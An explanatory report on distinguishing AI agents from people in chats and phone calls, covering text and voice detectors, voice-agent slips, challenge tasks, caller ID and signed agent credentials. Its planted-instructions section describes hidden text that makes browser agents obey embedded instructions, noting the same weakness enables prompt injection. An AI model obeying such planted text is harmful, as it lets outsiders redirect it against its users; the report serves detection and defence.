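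The longer an operator deals with a counterparty, the more chances the counterparty has to contradict itself. The operator can ask on Thursday about something the counterparty mentioned on Monday, or notice that it never sleeps. Hardly anyone has measured how well this works over days, apart from a week-long experiment on romance scams. The evidence from single conversations is discouraging. Only nine of the Finnish judgements relied on consistency with earlier answers, and they were no better than chance. Accuracy also did not improve with the number of messages in the 15-minute rounds. Software that stores and searches the whole conversation, as Wellyanto and colleagues' system did with old messages, should contradict itself less than a forgetful person does, and it can hide its sleepless schedule even more easily.

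### Planted instructions

An operator can place an instruction where a person will not notice it but a language model will read it, such as a request to include a particular odd word in the reply. A model that follows the instruction reveals that it is a machine. The same tendency to follow embedded instructions makes the operator's own bot vulnerable to prompt injection.

Rilla and colleagues hid their instructions in three ways. One caught all five agents that used the free browser software, in every run, but none of the commercial agents. The other two caught a single run between them. Instructions to reveal the agent's own prompt caught nothing. The commercial agents can view the page as an image, where the hidden text isn't visible, just as it isn't visible to a person.

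A counterparty that obeys a hidden instruction to write an odd word is very probably using a language model, since a person would have no reason to write it. The main exception is someone whose screen reader speaks the hidden text aloud, so the instruction should be harmless and easy for a puzzled person to ignore. A counterparty that does not obey may be a person or a machine.

### Detectors of machine-written text

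Some detectors score how predictable a text is to a language model, on the reasoning that machine text consists largely of words to which a model assigns a high probability. GPTZero, a commercial detector, works partly this way. Others, such as Pangram, are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine text to tell the two apart.

The best AI-text detectors are very good on long passages. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages as AI, all by well-known writers, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of AI passages written from a simple prompt. When the model had seen five samples of an author's work and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10 to 18% of the passages.

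Chat messages are much shorter. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why a detector that is safe on long texts may not be on short ones. The score is an average over tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes, and an average of few tokens varies more. If someone sets a cut-off on texts of n₀ tokens, and the typical human score is the same at every length, the false positive rate on texts of n tokens is

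1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the number of standard deviations corresponding to the original rate (2.33 for 1%). At a quarter of the original length, the square root is one half, so 2.33 falls to 1.16 and the rate rises from 1% to 12%.

Binoculars is a free detector that compares a text's predictability under two related models. In one test, a cut-off set to flag 5% of 200-token human texts flagged 29% of ten-token ones. A simpler detector, log-likelihood, flagged only 1% of the ten-token texts, because short human texts are less predictable under its model. An operator can restore the 5% rate by setting a separate cut-off for each length, but the detector then misses most short machine text. Binoculars caught 11% of machine text at ten tokens, 22% at 50 and 59% at 200. The log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens, or some 800 English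 words, to catch 80%.

Trained classifiers work better on short text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram remained largely accurate below 50 words, while GPTZero and Originality.ai were unsuitable at that length. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a detector for Kazakh wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human texts as machine-written. Training on shorter texts halved that rate, and adjusting the cut-off for text length reduced it to 1.3%, while the detector still caught two-thirds of machine texts.

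An operator should combine all of a counterparty's messages into one text before scoring anything, so that the detector has more text to analyze.

People writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple constructions, which are predictable to a language model. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts a 2023 study of seven detectors on English-exam essays by Chinese students, in which one detector flagged nearly 98% as machine-written. Turnitin, which sells such software, later reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Hardly any chat message is that long, so this finding offers little reassurance about text conversations.

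There is no simple correction for this either. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers with the same manuscripts after professional editing. Across 13 detectors, the false positive rate on human text ranged from 0% to 100%, and the same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'.

People who edit with AI are the hardest case. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), an AI tool polished human-written abstracts, and Pangram then flagged 64 to 80% of them and GPTZero 38 to 49%. Such a flag may be correct about the words, but if a customer used an assistant to translate a complaint, it is a false positive for someone asking whether the customer is a person. Detectors also miss machine-written text. In the same study, fewer than 4% of machine-written abstracts remained detectable after software reworded them to sound human,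 although Jabarian and Imas found Pangram robust to one such tool.

### Recognising the model

Fingerprinting tries to identify the model or agent software at the other end of a conversation. Detectors do something similar without naming the model. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPTZero on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's game, and it picked the human in 89% of them. Given one conversation at a time, which is what an operator usually has, it was right 77% of the time. Giving the model a persona made no difference. But when the machine was ELIZA, GPTZero picked the human in only 59% of pairs, although any reader can tell that ELIZA is a machine. GPTZero seems to recognise patterns typical of the language models whose text it was trained on, so a new or heavily retrained model may evade detection until the vendor updates it. The models in these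 transcripts were all older than the detector.

Agent software leaves traces of its own. The nine agents in Rilla and colleagues' survey each failed a different combination of checks. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) traces the most useful signals to the way browser-automation tools generate events, such as a cursor that jumps to a button without crossing the space between. The people in that study had only solved CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while the agents had also filled in forms, so typing alone would have distinguished the two groups. The difference remained after the researchers removed the features that depended on the task, but a change to the automation tool could eliminate it.

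An operator with many conversations can also compare them. All nine agents' free-text answers differed clearly from those of 3,242 people who had taken the same survey, and differed more than their timing or ratings did. These are differences between averages, so they don't show that a single answer can identify an agent. Identifying the model with certainty still doesn't reveal who is running it, since anyone can rent the same model.

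### Multiplying weak signals

If several signals are independent, an operator can combine them by multiplying the odds that the other party is a machine by each signal's likelihood ratio, which is the signal's probability from a machine divided by its probability from a person.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages of about 150 words, of which machines wrote 1,000, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. It runs two of the free detectors that Janga and Zhan tested at 200 tokens. Log-likelihood flagged 36.3% of machine texts and 5.8% of human ones, a ratio of 6.3. Log-rank, which scores how high each token stands among the model's guesses, flagged 37.0% and 5.4%, a ratio of 6.8. If both flag a message, the calculation gives

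1/9 × 6.3 × 6.8 ≈ 4.8

Odds of 4.8 to 1 are a probability of 83%, which looks like a strong result from two weak tests.

But both detectors use the same model, GPT-2, to score the same words, so a person whose plain style sets off one will probably set off the other. The first detector flags 363 machine messages and about 521 human ones. Suppose the second also flags 90% of those machine messages (327) and 80% of those human ones (417). A message with two flags then has a 44% probability of having come from a machine, hardly more than the 41% after the first flag. The calculation should have used a ratio of 1.1 (90 divided by 80) for the second detector instead of 6.8.

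To find the right ratio, an operator has to run both tests on the same messages, known to come from people or machines, and count how often the tests agree. Signals of different kinds, such as wording and typing, should overlap less, but they can still share a cause. For example, a customer who pastes in a reply polished by an assistant will trigger both the paste log and the text detector.

### When a machine judges, or only machines may enter

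A bot can also use a language model to judge whether its counterparty is human. On the paired transcripts, Hager and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 picked the human 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, against 55% for the people who had held the conversations. In pairs with a persona, accuracy fell from 96% to 59% for Claude, from 93% to 58% for GPT-5.5, and from 69% to 40% for the human judges. So a persona can fool a scammer's bot that judges by the meaning of the conversation, just as it can fool a human scammer, while a statistical detector resists it better. The models only read finished transcripts, and one that could choose its own questions might do better.

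*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into group discussions where each participant judged whether the others were human or machine. Some models passed for human, and there were several unexpected mistakes. These findings are roughly in line with the other results.

Some services want to recognise agents so they can serve them, and *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* argues for treating agents as a separate class of traffic. A service meant only for agents can reverse the CAPTCHA by setting a test that is easy for bots and hard for people. *Bot or Human?* noted that memorisation and computation fit this description, so a service could set a long calculation and allow one second for the answer.

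Such a test would keep out nearly everyone who tried it by hand, but not a person who has a program solve the task and then types the messages. CAPTCHAs have the same weakness, since a bot's owner can pay a person to solve them. A simple script can also do arithmetic, so a service that wants to admit only agents driven by language models would have to add a task that requires reading. Even then, passing would show only that the visitor can use a model, not whose agent it is.

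### What a text exchange can establish

An operator learns almost nothing from a short conversation that seems human, and should keep its initial estimate of whether the other party is a machine. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human. Even people who are suspicious and have money at stake may fail to spot a machine. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model pose as a customer to 53 people selling illicit video chats on Telegram. Of the 38 who replied, 30 carried on and gave payment details. The researchers checked every message before it was sent, and the median conversation lasted only three rounds, so the model did not have to pose as a customer for long.

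Positive evidence is more informative. A reply that obeys a planted instruction almost certainly passed through a language model. A passage of several hundred words that a good detector flags very probably did too, unless machines are rare among the senders. A detector with no false positives in a test of 495 passages could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. If only 1% of a company's long emails came from machines, as many as two in five flags could then be false. False flags could be far more common for customers writing in a second language, and certainly would be for those who polish their emails with AI.

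These results concern how the text was produced, and a person may have read and approved every word. They justify a second look, or a request for proof through another channel, before the operator does anything costly, but they don't justify turning a customer away. An operator that would refund a person based on a chat alone should assume it will also refund machines.

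## Telling a machine from a person on a phone call

A phone call gives a listener more clues than a chat does. The other party has to answer almost at once, handle interruptions and produce a voice, and software can fail at each of these. But a person may also be using a synthetic voice.

### How a voice agent works and where it slips

Most voice agents are cascades. A speech recogniser turns the caller's audio into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. A separate detector decides when the caller has finished speaking. A speech-to-speech model instead takes in audio and produces audio without these separate stages. Some are full-duplex, meaning they can process incoming speech while talking.

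Each stage of a cascade adds delay. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's speech-to-speech model GPT-Live with two cascades built with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit. Each agent negotiated freight rates in 77 calls with a program that played recordings of a haulier. The median wait for a reply was 2.6 seconds with Pipecat, 3.1 with LiveKit and 2.4 with GPT-Live. Between people, the most common gap is under 0.2 seconds. When an agent had to use another program to check a price or record an agreement, the wait grew by about a second.

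Although the calls did not go through the telephone network, which would have added more delay, the frameworks' own logs understated the wait by 9% for Pipecat and 22% for LiveKit, mostly because they left out the audio's travel time. If Apate measures its 300 milliseconds in the same way, the scammers who talk to its bots wait longer than that.

Newer systems are faster. *D2* (2026) describes a full-duplex model that starts to answer after about 0.5 seconds, and *HiThink Turn* (2026) reports 0.6 seconds for a cascade, both in laboratory tests. But faster models can interrupt more. D2 started talking during 79% of the pauses that the test placed in the middle of a speaker's turn, while a slower model in the same comparison did so during 28% but took 5.6 seconds to answer. LiveKit's more cautious detector waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds in 31% of replies. A listener can test for these problems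 by pausing halfway through an order number. Many agents will either cut in during the pause or leave a long silence once the number is complete.

Agents also have trouble with the small sounds listeners make to show that they are following. *Everything Counts* (2025) explains that many agents treat any speech as an attempt to take a turn and any pause after it as the end of that turn, so an "uh huh" makes them stop talking. When Popoca Moran and colleagues played an "ajá" (the Spanish "uh-huh") or something similar over the agents, Pipecat stopped talking 26 times out of 28 and LiveKit 21 out of 22. GPT-Live stopped 20 times out of 29, but it also paused in 13 of 29 comparison moments when nothing was playing.

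Some agents treated the murmur as consent. In one call the haulier had asked for 18,000 pesos, and Pipecat's agent was offering sixteen thousand and something when the program played an "ok". The agent recorded a deal at 16,500 and hung up. Mistakes like this happened in three of Pipecat's 15 calls, two of LiveKit's and none of GPT-Live's.

Corrections also caused trouble for the cascades. The haulier's line "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred" came up in 13 calls with each agent. Of the twelve cascade replies that showed which figure the agent had taken in, eleven had the wrong one, usually because the recogniser had dropped the "five hundred". GPT-Live had the right figure in all seven of its replies that showed one.

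These slips are useful evidence, but nobody in the study ran the same tests on people, who also stop when someone talks over them. The agents also ran on default settings, which developers can change. AI Rudder sells an assistant that phones businesses, and its chief executive said in the company's *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026) that a single "mm-hmm" can ruin a call. The company trained a model specifically to ignore such sounds. A caller that passes the test may therefore be a better agent rather than a person.

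### Rhythm at the start of the call

Some machines are recognizable within seconds by the pace of their speech. In *FEND*, Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026) randomly sampled 1,000 calls that voice agents had placed for customers of their company, Observe.AI. A person answered 48.1% of them, voicemail 44.6%, an AI system 6.9% and a recorded menu 0.4%. The AI systems were all call screeners, which answer a personal phone and ask who is calling and why.

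The researchers first tried to recognise the AI systems by the sound of their voices. The one acoustic measurement that passed their checks had an AUC of only 0.624, where 0.5 is guessing. They then used the start and end times of each word. People pause between words to think and breathe, while a synthetic voice speaks more continuously, and a classifier using these gaps had an AUC of 0.952. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of people, it caught 77% of the AI systems.

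That result comes from 67 AI calls and 62 human ones, because the method needs an opening of at least four words and most people just say "Hello?". The length of the opening is itself a clue, since nearly all the AI systems spoke at least four words but only 13% of the people did. However, the AI systems all seem to have been the same product, so the classifier may have learned patterns specific to that product. An operator who wants to avoid detection can also easily change the pacing.

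The full system, which also looks for voicemail and menus, mislabelled 7 of 241 people, or 2.9%. Older software for detecting answering machines did far worse. Asterisk, a widely used open-source telephone system, labelled 66% of people in a public set of recordings as machines, and 30% after the researchers tuned it. It is designed for short greetings, so it labels anyone who says more than a few words as a recording. The new system was weaker at distinguishing one kind of machine from another, and labelled 18 of the 35 AI screeners in the test as voicemail.

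### Synthetic-speech detectors and the equal error rate

Another approach examines the audio instead of the conversation, looking for traces of synthesis such as an unnatural spread of frequencies or an echo that comes and goes. As with text detectors, the user picks a cut-off, and one that flags fewer real voices also misses more fakes. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the cut-off where the two kinds of error are equally likely. At that cut-off, a detector with an EER of 5% flags 5% of real voices and misses 5% of fakes. An EER of 50% is no better than guessing.

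The equal error rate (EER) can be a poor guide for an operator who receives few synthetic calls and needs very few false alarms. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, tested one of Microsoft's detectors on several public sets of recordings. Its EER was 2.8% on one set and 3.8% on another, but when they set the cut-off to allow 1% false alarms, it missed 7% of the fakes in the first set and 34% in the second.

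Detectors do best on the test sets that researchers use to compare them. The best known of these sets come from ASVspoof, a series of public contests. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) cites an academic leaderboard on which four commercial detectors have equal error rates (EERs) between 0.38% and 0.79% on the latest set, ASVspoof 5. That paper comes from another vendor, which reports that its own detector makes about one error in 1,300 recordings, including those that imitate a mobile call. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) introduced the leaderboard, which covers 14 sets. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports that its own system had the best pooled EER across them, 1.5%, in July 2026.

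Freely available detectors fare much worse with new voices. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight of them on speech from ten recent synthesis systems. The best had an equal error rate (EER) of 29%, and the other seven ranged from 39% to 58%. Both the best detector and one with an EER of 52% were trained on ASVspoof 5, so a good public training set doesn't guarantee good performance. Ordinary MP3 compression raised the best detector's EER from 27% to 48%. Adding white noise lowered it to 17%, which suggests that the detector relies on accidental features of the recordings.

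Detectors often rely on artefacts above 8 kHz, which phone codecs (the methods that compress speech for transmission) discard, according to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025). In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a detector's equal error rate (EER) on recordings from the internet was 8% before compression and 25% after the heaviest conventional compression, though mild compression made no difference. Training the detector on many kinds of compressed speech did not solve the problem, and its EER on uncompressed recordings rose to 18%. Such training probably makes a detector more likely to flag real people on poor lines as machines.

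*Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) looked for signs of synthetic speech that remain after a phone call's compression. A simple classifier using 36 measurements of the voice had an equal error rate of 9.5% on clean recordings, and 23.5% on recordings that came from unfamiliar synthesisers and had mostly passed through codecs or a telephone network. A version using only four measurements, all related to the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, went from 17.0% to 22.9% and varied much less from one type of line to another. This resonance tends to be higher and more variable in real voices. The signs that survive a phone line are therefore fairly stable but too weak for screening callers.

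In the most realistic test, Delgado and colleagues had 80 people role-play honest and fraudulent calls to a call centre, using their own phones and whichever voice-cloning tools they liked. Some fed the fake voice directly into the phone and others played it through a loudspeaker. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best detector caught 88% of the directly fed voices and 76% of those played through a loudspeaker. Adding training recordings that had passed through real phone calls helped more than using a model about 90 times larger.

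If a detector catches 88% of synthetic voices and wrongly flags 1% of real ones, and one caller in a hundred has a synthetic voice, slightly less than half of the callers it flags will have synthetic voices. Commercial detectors may do better. To test them, the company Podonos has passed 4,524 clips, with hidden labels, through the codecs of landline and mobile networks. In November 2026, nobody had published results for the phone versions, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026).

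People are unreliable at telling cloned voices from real ones. Many studies put their accuracy at spotting cloned voices between 60% and 80%, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). In another study, participants who heard a clone of a university professor they knew correctly identified the cloned voice in only 37% of cases. People have also become suspicious of real voices. The 1,768 participants in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) were less accurate on genuine recordings than on most kinds of fake.

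Detectors wrongly flag some people more than others. *Pitch Imperfect* (2025) warns that a detector based on melody and rhythm could mistake monotone voices or speech disorders for synthetic speech. *SCDF* (2025) found that detectors scored fake speech differently across the five languages it tested.

### A synthetic voice, a cloned voice and a machine

A synthetic voice is any voice that software produces, and a cloned voice is one that imitates a particular person. A detector of synthetic speech cannot tell whether a voice is a clone, because that depends on whose voice it resembles. Comparing the voice with a recording of the customer doesn't show whether it is a clone either, since a good clone will also match.

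In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested two practising forensic voice examiners, who compare recordings for criminal cases. The recordings were genuine, synthetic, or contained one synthetic sentence among four. The examiners sometimes judged that synthetic speech supported the conclusion that the speaker was the same, even when they had explicitly considered that it might be synthetic. A bank that wants to detect clones needs to check both whether the voice matches and whether it is synthetic, though the two results together still leave several possibilities.

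| | Voice matches the customer's | Voice doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Natural speech | The customer, or a recording of the customer | Another person, such as a spouse or a thief |
| Synthetic speech | An impostor with a clone, or a customer whose speech aid copies their own voice | An assistant, a speech aid with a stock voice, or a scammer's bot |

Some callers with synthetic voices are people. Someone who has lost their voice may type sentences for a device to speak, and an impostor may use software that changes their voice into another person's as they speak. A detector that flags either voice as synthetic is correct, even though the caller is human. Other synthetic voices belong to lawful assistants such as AI Rudder's CALL-E, which introduces itself as a voice agent unless the user changes the wording. A company that hangs up on every synthetic voice will therefore hang up on some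 honest people too.

### Asking the caller to whisper

Instead of waiting for a synthetic voice to slip, a listener can set the caller a task that voice software does badly. Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, developed this kind of challenge and response for company call centres that suspect a caller of using a voice converter. The procedure has five steps:

1. An employee asks the caller to say a given sentence in an unusual way, for example while whispering.
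2. The caller attempts it, which takes about six seconds.
3. Software scores the attempt and states how confident it is.
4. The company accepts a confident verdict and sends an uncertain one to a person for review.
5. The company either continues the call or rejects it and alerts the genuine customer.

The sentence changes each time, so an impostor cannot prepare a recording. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of three failures:

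score = ⅓ × [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)]

Here C is 1 if the caller did the task and 0 if not, W is the share of words lost, and R is a rating out of 5 for how natural the speech sounds. A score above 0.25 counts as fake.

To test 20 candidate tasks, the researchers recorded 100 people and used a voice converter to make each person sound like each of the others. Detection from ordinary speech had an AUC of 56%, hardly better than guessing. The ten best tasks averaged 88.7%. The table shows some of the best and worst tasks, along with the share of genuine speakers who, according to human judges, completed each one.

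| Task | AUC | Genuine speakers who did it properly | Average score, genuine | Average score, fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play instrumental music while speaking | 98% | 96% | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Cup a hand over the mouth | 97% | 87% | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Say foreign words | 97% | 99% | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Whisper | 92% | 95% | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Hold the nose | 63% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Clap | 51% | 85% | 0.19 | 0.22 |

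Honest callers can fail too. Some misunderstand the task or do it half-heartedly, and one in eight did not even cup a hand properly. Others do it correctly but still sound bad. The average genuine whisper scored 0.22, just under the cut-off, so many real whispers must have scored above it. Mittal and colleagues did not calibrate the system for people with lisps or other speech impediments, which they list as future work. A caller with a speech aid cannot whisper, a driver with both hands on the wheel cannot cup one over the mouth, and a lawful AI assistant will usually fail as well.

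On a harder set with equal numbers of real and fake voices, the software was right 87.7% of the time and unaided people 72.6%. People who could see the software's verdict were right 79.4% of the time. Letting the software overrule them when it was more confident raised this to 84.5%, still below the software alone. If the software were equally likely to misjudge a real voice and a fake one, and only 1% of callers were fakes, about one flagged caller in fifteen would be a fake. That means the test makes sense only for callers who already look suspicious.

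Mittal and colleagues argue that some task will always defeat voice software, because the software does not simulate the physics of a human mouth. But six of the nine tasks in an earlier system, D-CAPTCHA, no longer worked against the newer converter in the 2024 study. The researchers had not tested commercial products such as those of ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices. *When Being Wrong Is Right* (2026) describes an audio CAPTCHA that mixes spoken digits that only people can make out with faint ones that only software can, so reporting the faint ones identifies a solver as software. The paper adds that such differences between human and machine hearing are becoming harder to sustain as models get better at interpreting sound in general.

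One successor, *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026), moves the test to the caller's phone. The phone emits ultrasound, records the reflections from the speaker's moving mouth, and adds a corresponding mark to the call. Software at the other end checks that the mark is valid, that somebody is speaking near the phone, and that the mouth movements match the words. Because the system measures the mouth directly, a better synthetic voice alone should not defeat it. But it works only if the caller's phone runs it, and callers whose phones don't are no more suspect than before. It would also exclude anyone who relies on a device to speak.

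### What caller ID vouches for

None of these tests shows where a call came from. Scammers often falsify the number on the recipient's screen, and the STIR/SHAKEN system lets telephone companies vouch for that number. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), STIR/SHAKEN is the most significant and widely implemented tool against illegal automated calls in the United States.

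The caller's telephone company attaches a digital signature to the call, and the recipient's company checks it. The signature includes one of three attestation levels. Full attestation (A) means the caller's company knows the customer and has established that they may use the number. Partial attestation (B) means it knows the customer but not whether they may use the number. Gateway attestation (C) means only that the company can identify where the call entered its network, such as a foreign carrier. A doctor who calls from a personal mobile but displays the surgery's number is doing nothing illegal, but would probably get a B.

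A scammer's bot can recite Google's opening sentence, but it should not be able to get an A-level caller ID attestation for one of Google's numbers. This can help a restaurant check whether Gemini is really calling. However, the attestation doesn't show whether the speaker is human, and a scammer who rents a number legitimately can get one too. Americans received 4.2 billion automated calls in April 2026, many of them legal.

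The system also works only on networks that use internet technology, so a call that crosses older equipment can lose its signature. *CallShield* (2026) proposes sending the caller's proof of identity through the audio of the call instead. Text messages have no equivalent system because the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, decided the technology was not ready.

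### Two agents that switched to tones

In a February 2025 demonstration called GibberLink, two voice agents recognised each other as machines during a call and switched from English to exchanging data as short bursts of sound. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built it at a London hackathon run by ElevenLabs (Yadav, 2025, *GibberLink*). The free program ggwave encodes the data, and the bursts can travel over an ordinary phone connection, according to ElevenLabs' *Gibberlink*.

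*Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, explains that the developers had given both agents the same function in advance, to end the spoken call and start the exchange of tones. They instructed each agent to use the function only if it realised that the other party was an AI agent and the other party confirmed that it wanted to switch.

The demonstration therefore did not involve any of the tests above. Each agent relied on what the other had said in plain English, and a person could have said the same things, though the call would then have switched to tones. Both sides also needed the same software. If their companies had not agreed on it, an assistant and a hotel's booking agent would have continued in English. Anyone can download GibberLink, so answering in the right tones shows only that the caller has a copy.

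## Credentials for AI agents and for people

A better proof than GibberLink's tones is one that only one party can produce and anyone can check. Public-key cryptography makes this possible. The party keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the message. If one character of the message changes, the check fails.

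An operator who receives a cryptographic signature doesn't have to judge the counterparty's typing or breathing. Detection tests give probabilities that depend on the base rate of machines, and the tests become less reliable as imitation improves. A signature check almost never accepts a forgery, whatever the base rate. The operator still has to establish what the signature means, because a key doesn't show who holds it or what that party is authorized to do.

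Some credentials identify an agent. Others, called personhood credentials, show that the holder is a real, distinct person without revealing which one.

### A signed web request, step by step

Many bots already identify themselves to websites, but the usual methods are weak. A bot can state its name in a text label, but any other bot can copy it. Its operator can publish the network addresses it uses, but cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers. The operator could also agree on a secret password with each site, but this becomes unmanageable beyond a few sites.

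The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has a project called Web Bot Auth to let bots sign their requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the method. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which screens website visitors for bots, and Major works at Google, whose assistant could use such signatures.

Suppose an AI assistant asks a shop's website whether a certain kettle is in stock:

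1. The assistant's operator has already created a pair of keys and published the public one in a list at a standard address on its own web domain. Each entry can have a start and end date, and the key in the draft's example is valid for 30 days.
2. The assistant prepares its request and chooses which parts to sign. These must include the shop's domain name, or the full address of the page it wants, and the address of the operator's key list.
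3. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key (a short code computed from it). It signs all of this with the private key and sends the signature along with the request.
4. The shop's server fetches the key list, unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the key with that fingerprint.
5. The server rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, then checks the signature and the expiry time.

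In symbols, the server accepts a signature σ over the text m if

Verify(K, m, σ) = true, and created ≤ now < expires

where K is a key on the list at the address that the assistant gave.

That address serves as the bot's name, so the operator can replace the keys regularly and sites will still recognise the bot as long as the address stays the same. But a server that looks up stored keys by fingerprint alone can attach the wrong name to a request. Suppose a scammer publishes a key on his own domain and sends the shop an ordinary signed request, so that the server stores the key. He then signs another request with the same key but gives Google's address. The server finds his key, confirms that the signature is valid and records the visit as Google's. Google would never notice, because the server has not fetched Google's list of keys. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to store each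 key together with the address it came from.

A valid signature shows only that somebody holding a key from that list signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major point out that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A scammer can register a domain name similar to Google's, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The signature is useful to a shop that already knows Google's real domain, or that wants to recognise a bot that behaved well in the past.

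The signature may also cover only the shop's domain name and the key list's address. In that case, anyone who sees the request, such as a company that relays the traffic, can attach the signature to a different request to the same shop until the signature expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, and the signature in its example lasts about three hours. A chat message usually travels in the body of a web request, which the draft doesn't require the signature to cover. Unless the operator adds a digest of the body (a fingerprint of its contents) to the signed parts, the shop knows whose bot signed but can't prove what the bot wrote.

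Meunier (2025) announced the two drafts behind the scheme to the IETF's web engineers in May 2025. The working group's version, adopted from Meunier and Major, is dated 1 September 2026 and expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it. It is not yet a Request for Comments, although the general method for signing web requests is. Some bots already sign their traffic in the format of an earlier draft. The scheme works only for web requests, so it can't help with phone calls, where STIR/SHAKEN at least authenticates the caller's number.

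### Giving an assistant limited authority

A signed request can show a shop that the request came from Google's assistant, but not which customer sent it or what that customer agreed to. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) argues that the shop should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific user, and that the user has granted the necessary permissions.

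Many people instead give the assistant their password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this a common pattern. The assistant then cannot be told apart from the customer, and nobody can show afterwards which of them placed an order.

South and colleagues compare delegation with the way a calendar app already gets access to a person's calendar. The usual standard for this is OAuth, which lets people grant access without handing over a password. Suppose Ana wants her assistant to return a kettle:

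1. The assistant sends Ana to the shop's own sign-in page, along with the permission it wants, which is to return this one order and have up to $40 refunded to the original card.
2. Ana signs in and approves. The assistant never sees her password.
3. The shop issues a token, a signed record that names Ana, the assistant, the permission, the service that should accept it and an expiry time. The token also contains the fingerprint of the assistant's own key.
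4. The assistant presents the token with its request and signs the request with that key.
5. The shop checks the token and the signature, then processes the return.
6. If Ana changes her mind before that, she withdraws the permission in her account, and the shop refuses the token.

Each check in step 5 stops a different kind of misuse.

| The shop checks that | This stops |
|---|---|
| its own signature on the token is valid | an assistant that writes its own permission |
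| the key that signed the request matches the token | a thief who copied only the token |
| the token names this service | another company that received the token and reuses it |
| the request falls within the permission | an assistant that returns a different order or redirects the refund |
| the token is in date and Ana has not withdrawn it | use after the job is done |

Ordinary OAuth permissions are often much broader, such as access to all of a customer's orders. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows narrower ones like Ana's. Engineers are also working on Transaction Tokens, which should reduce the authority each time one agent passes a task to another. SpruceID, which sells identity software, proposed to NIST a similar division between identity and permissions. An agent would keep one lasting identity, tied to the organisation that owns it, while each permission would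 cover a single task and soon expire.

Asking the user to approve every step works badly. NIST warns that an assistant that asks too often trains its user to tap "allow" just to make the requests stop. Criminals who have stolen a password sometimes use the same tactic, sending the victim login approval requests until the victim accepts one. Here, Ana has to make only one decision, and she can understand it.

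### IDs, agent cards and payment schemes

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, with information that the other party can look up. If an assistant books a table for ten and nobody comes, the restaurant needs to know more than which company's software made the booking, and it could use the ID to find out whom to contact. An investigator could use the ID to trace an incident, and a user could check whether a system has a safety certificate. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified where systems make financial transactions or contact real people.

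Web Bot Auth, in contrast, may give millions of sessions the same address, though an operator can add a session number to the signed parts of a request. If that number can be traced to a customer, it can also be used to track them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists as open questions when an ID should link to information about the user and how to keep attackers from using IDs to target particular agents.

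An agent card is a file in which an operator describes its agent. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes one for Web Bot Auth that lists the bot's identity, purpose and keys, and how many requests to expect. The May draft had its own format, but by June the IETF draft had switched to the fields that OAuth applications already use to register. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (2025) also uses agent cards, which list what an agent can do and how other agents can connect to it. In both cases the operator writes the card, so a dishonest operator can write a false one.

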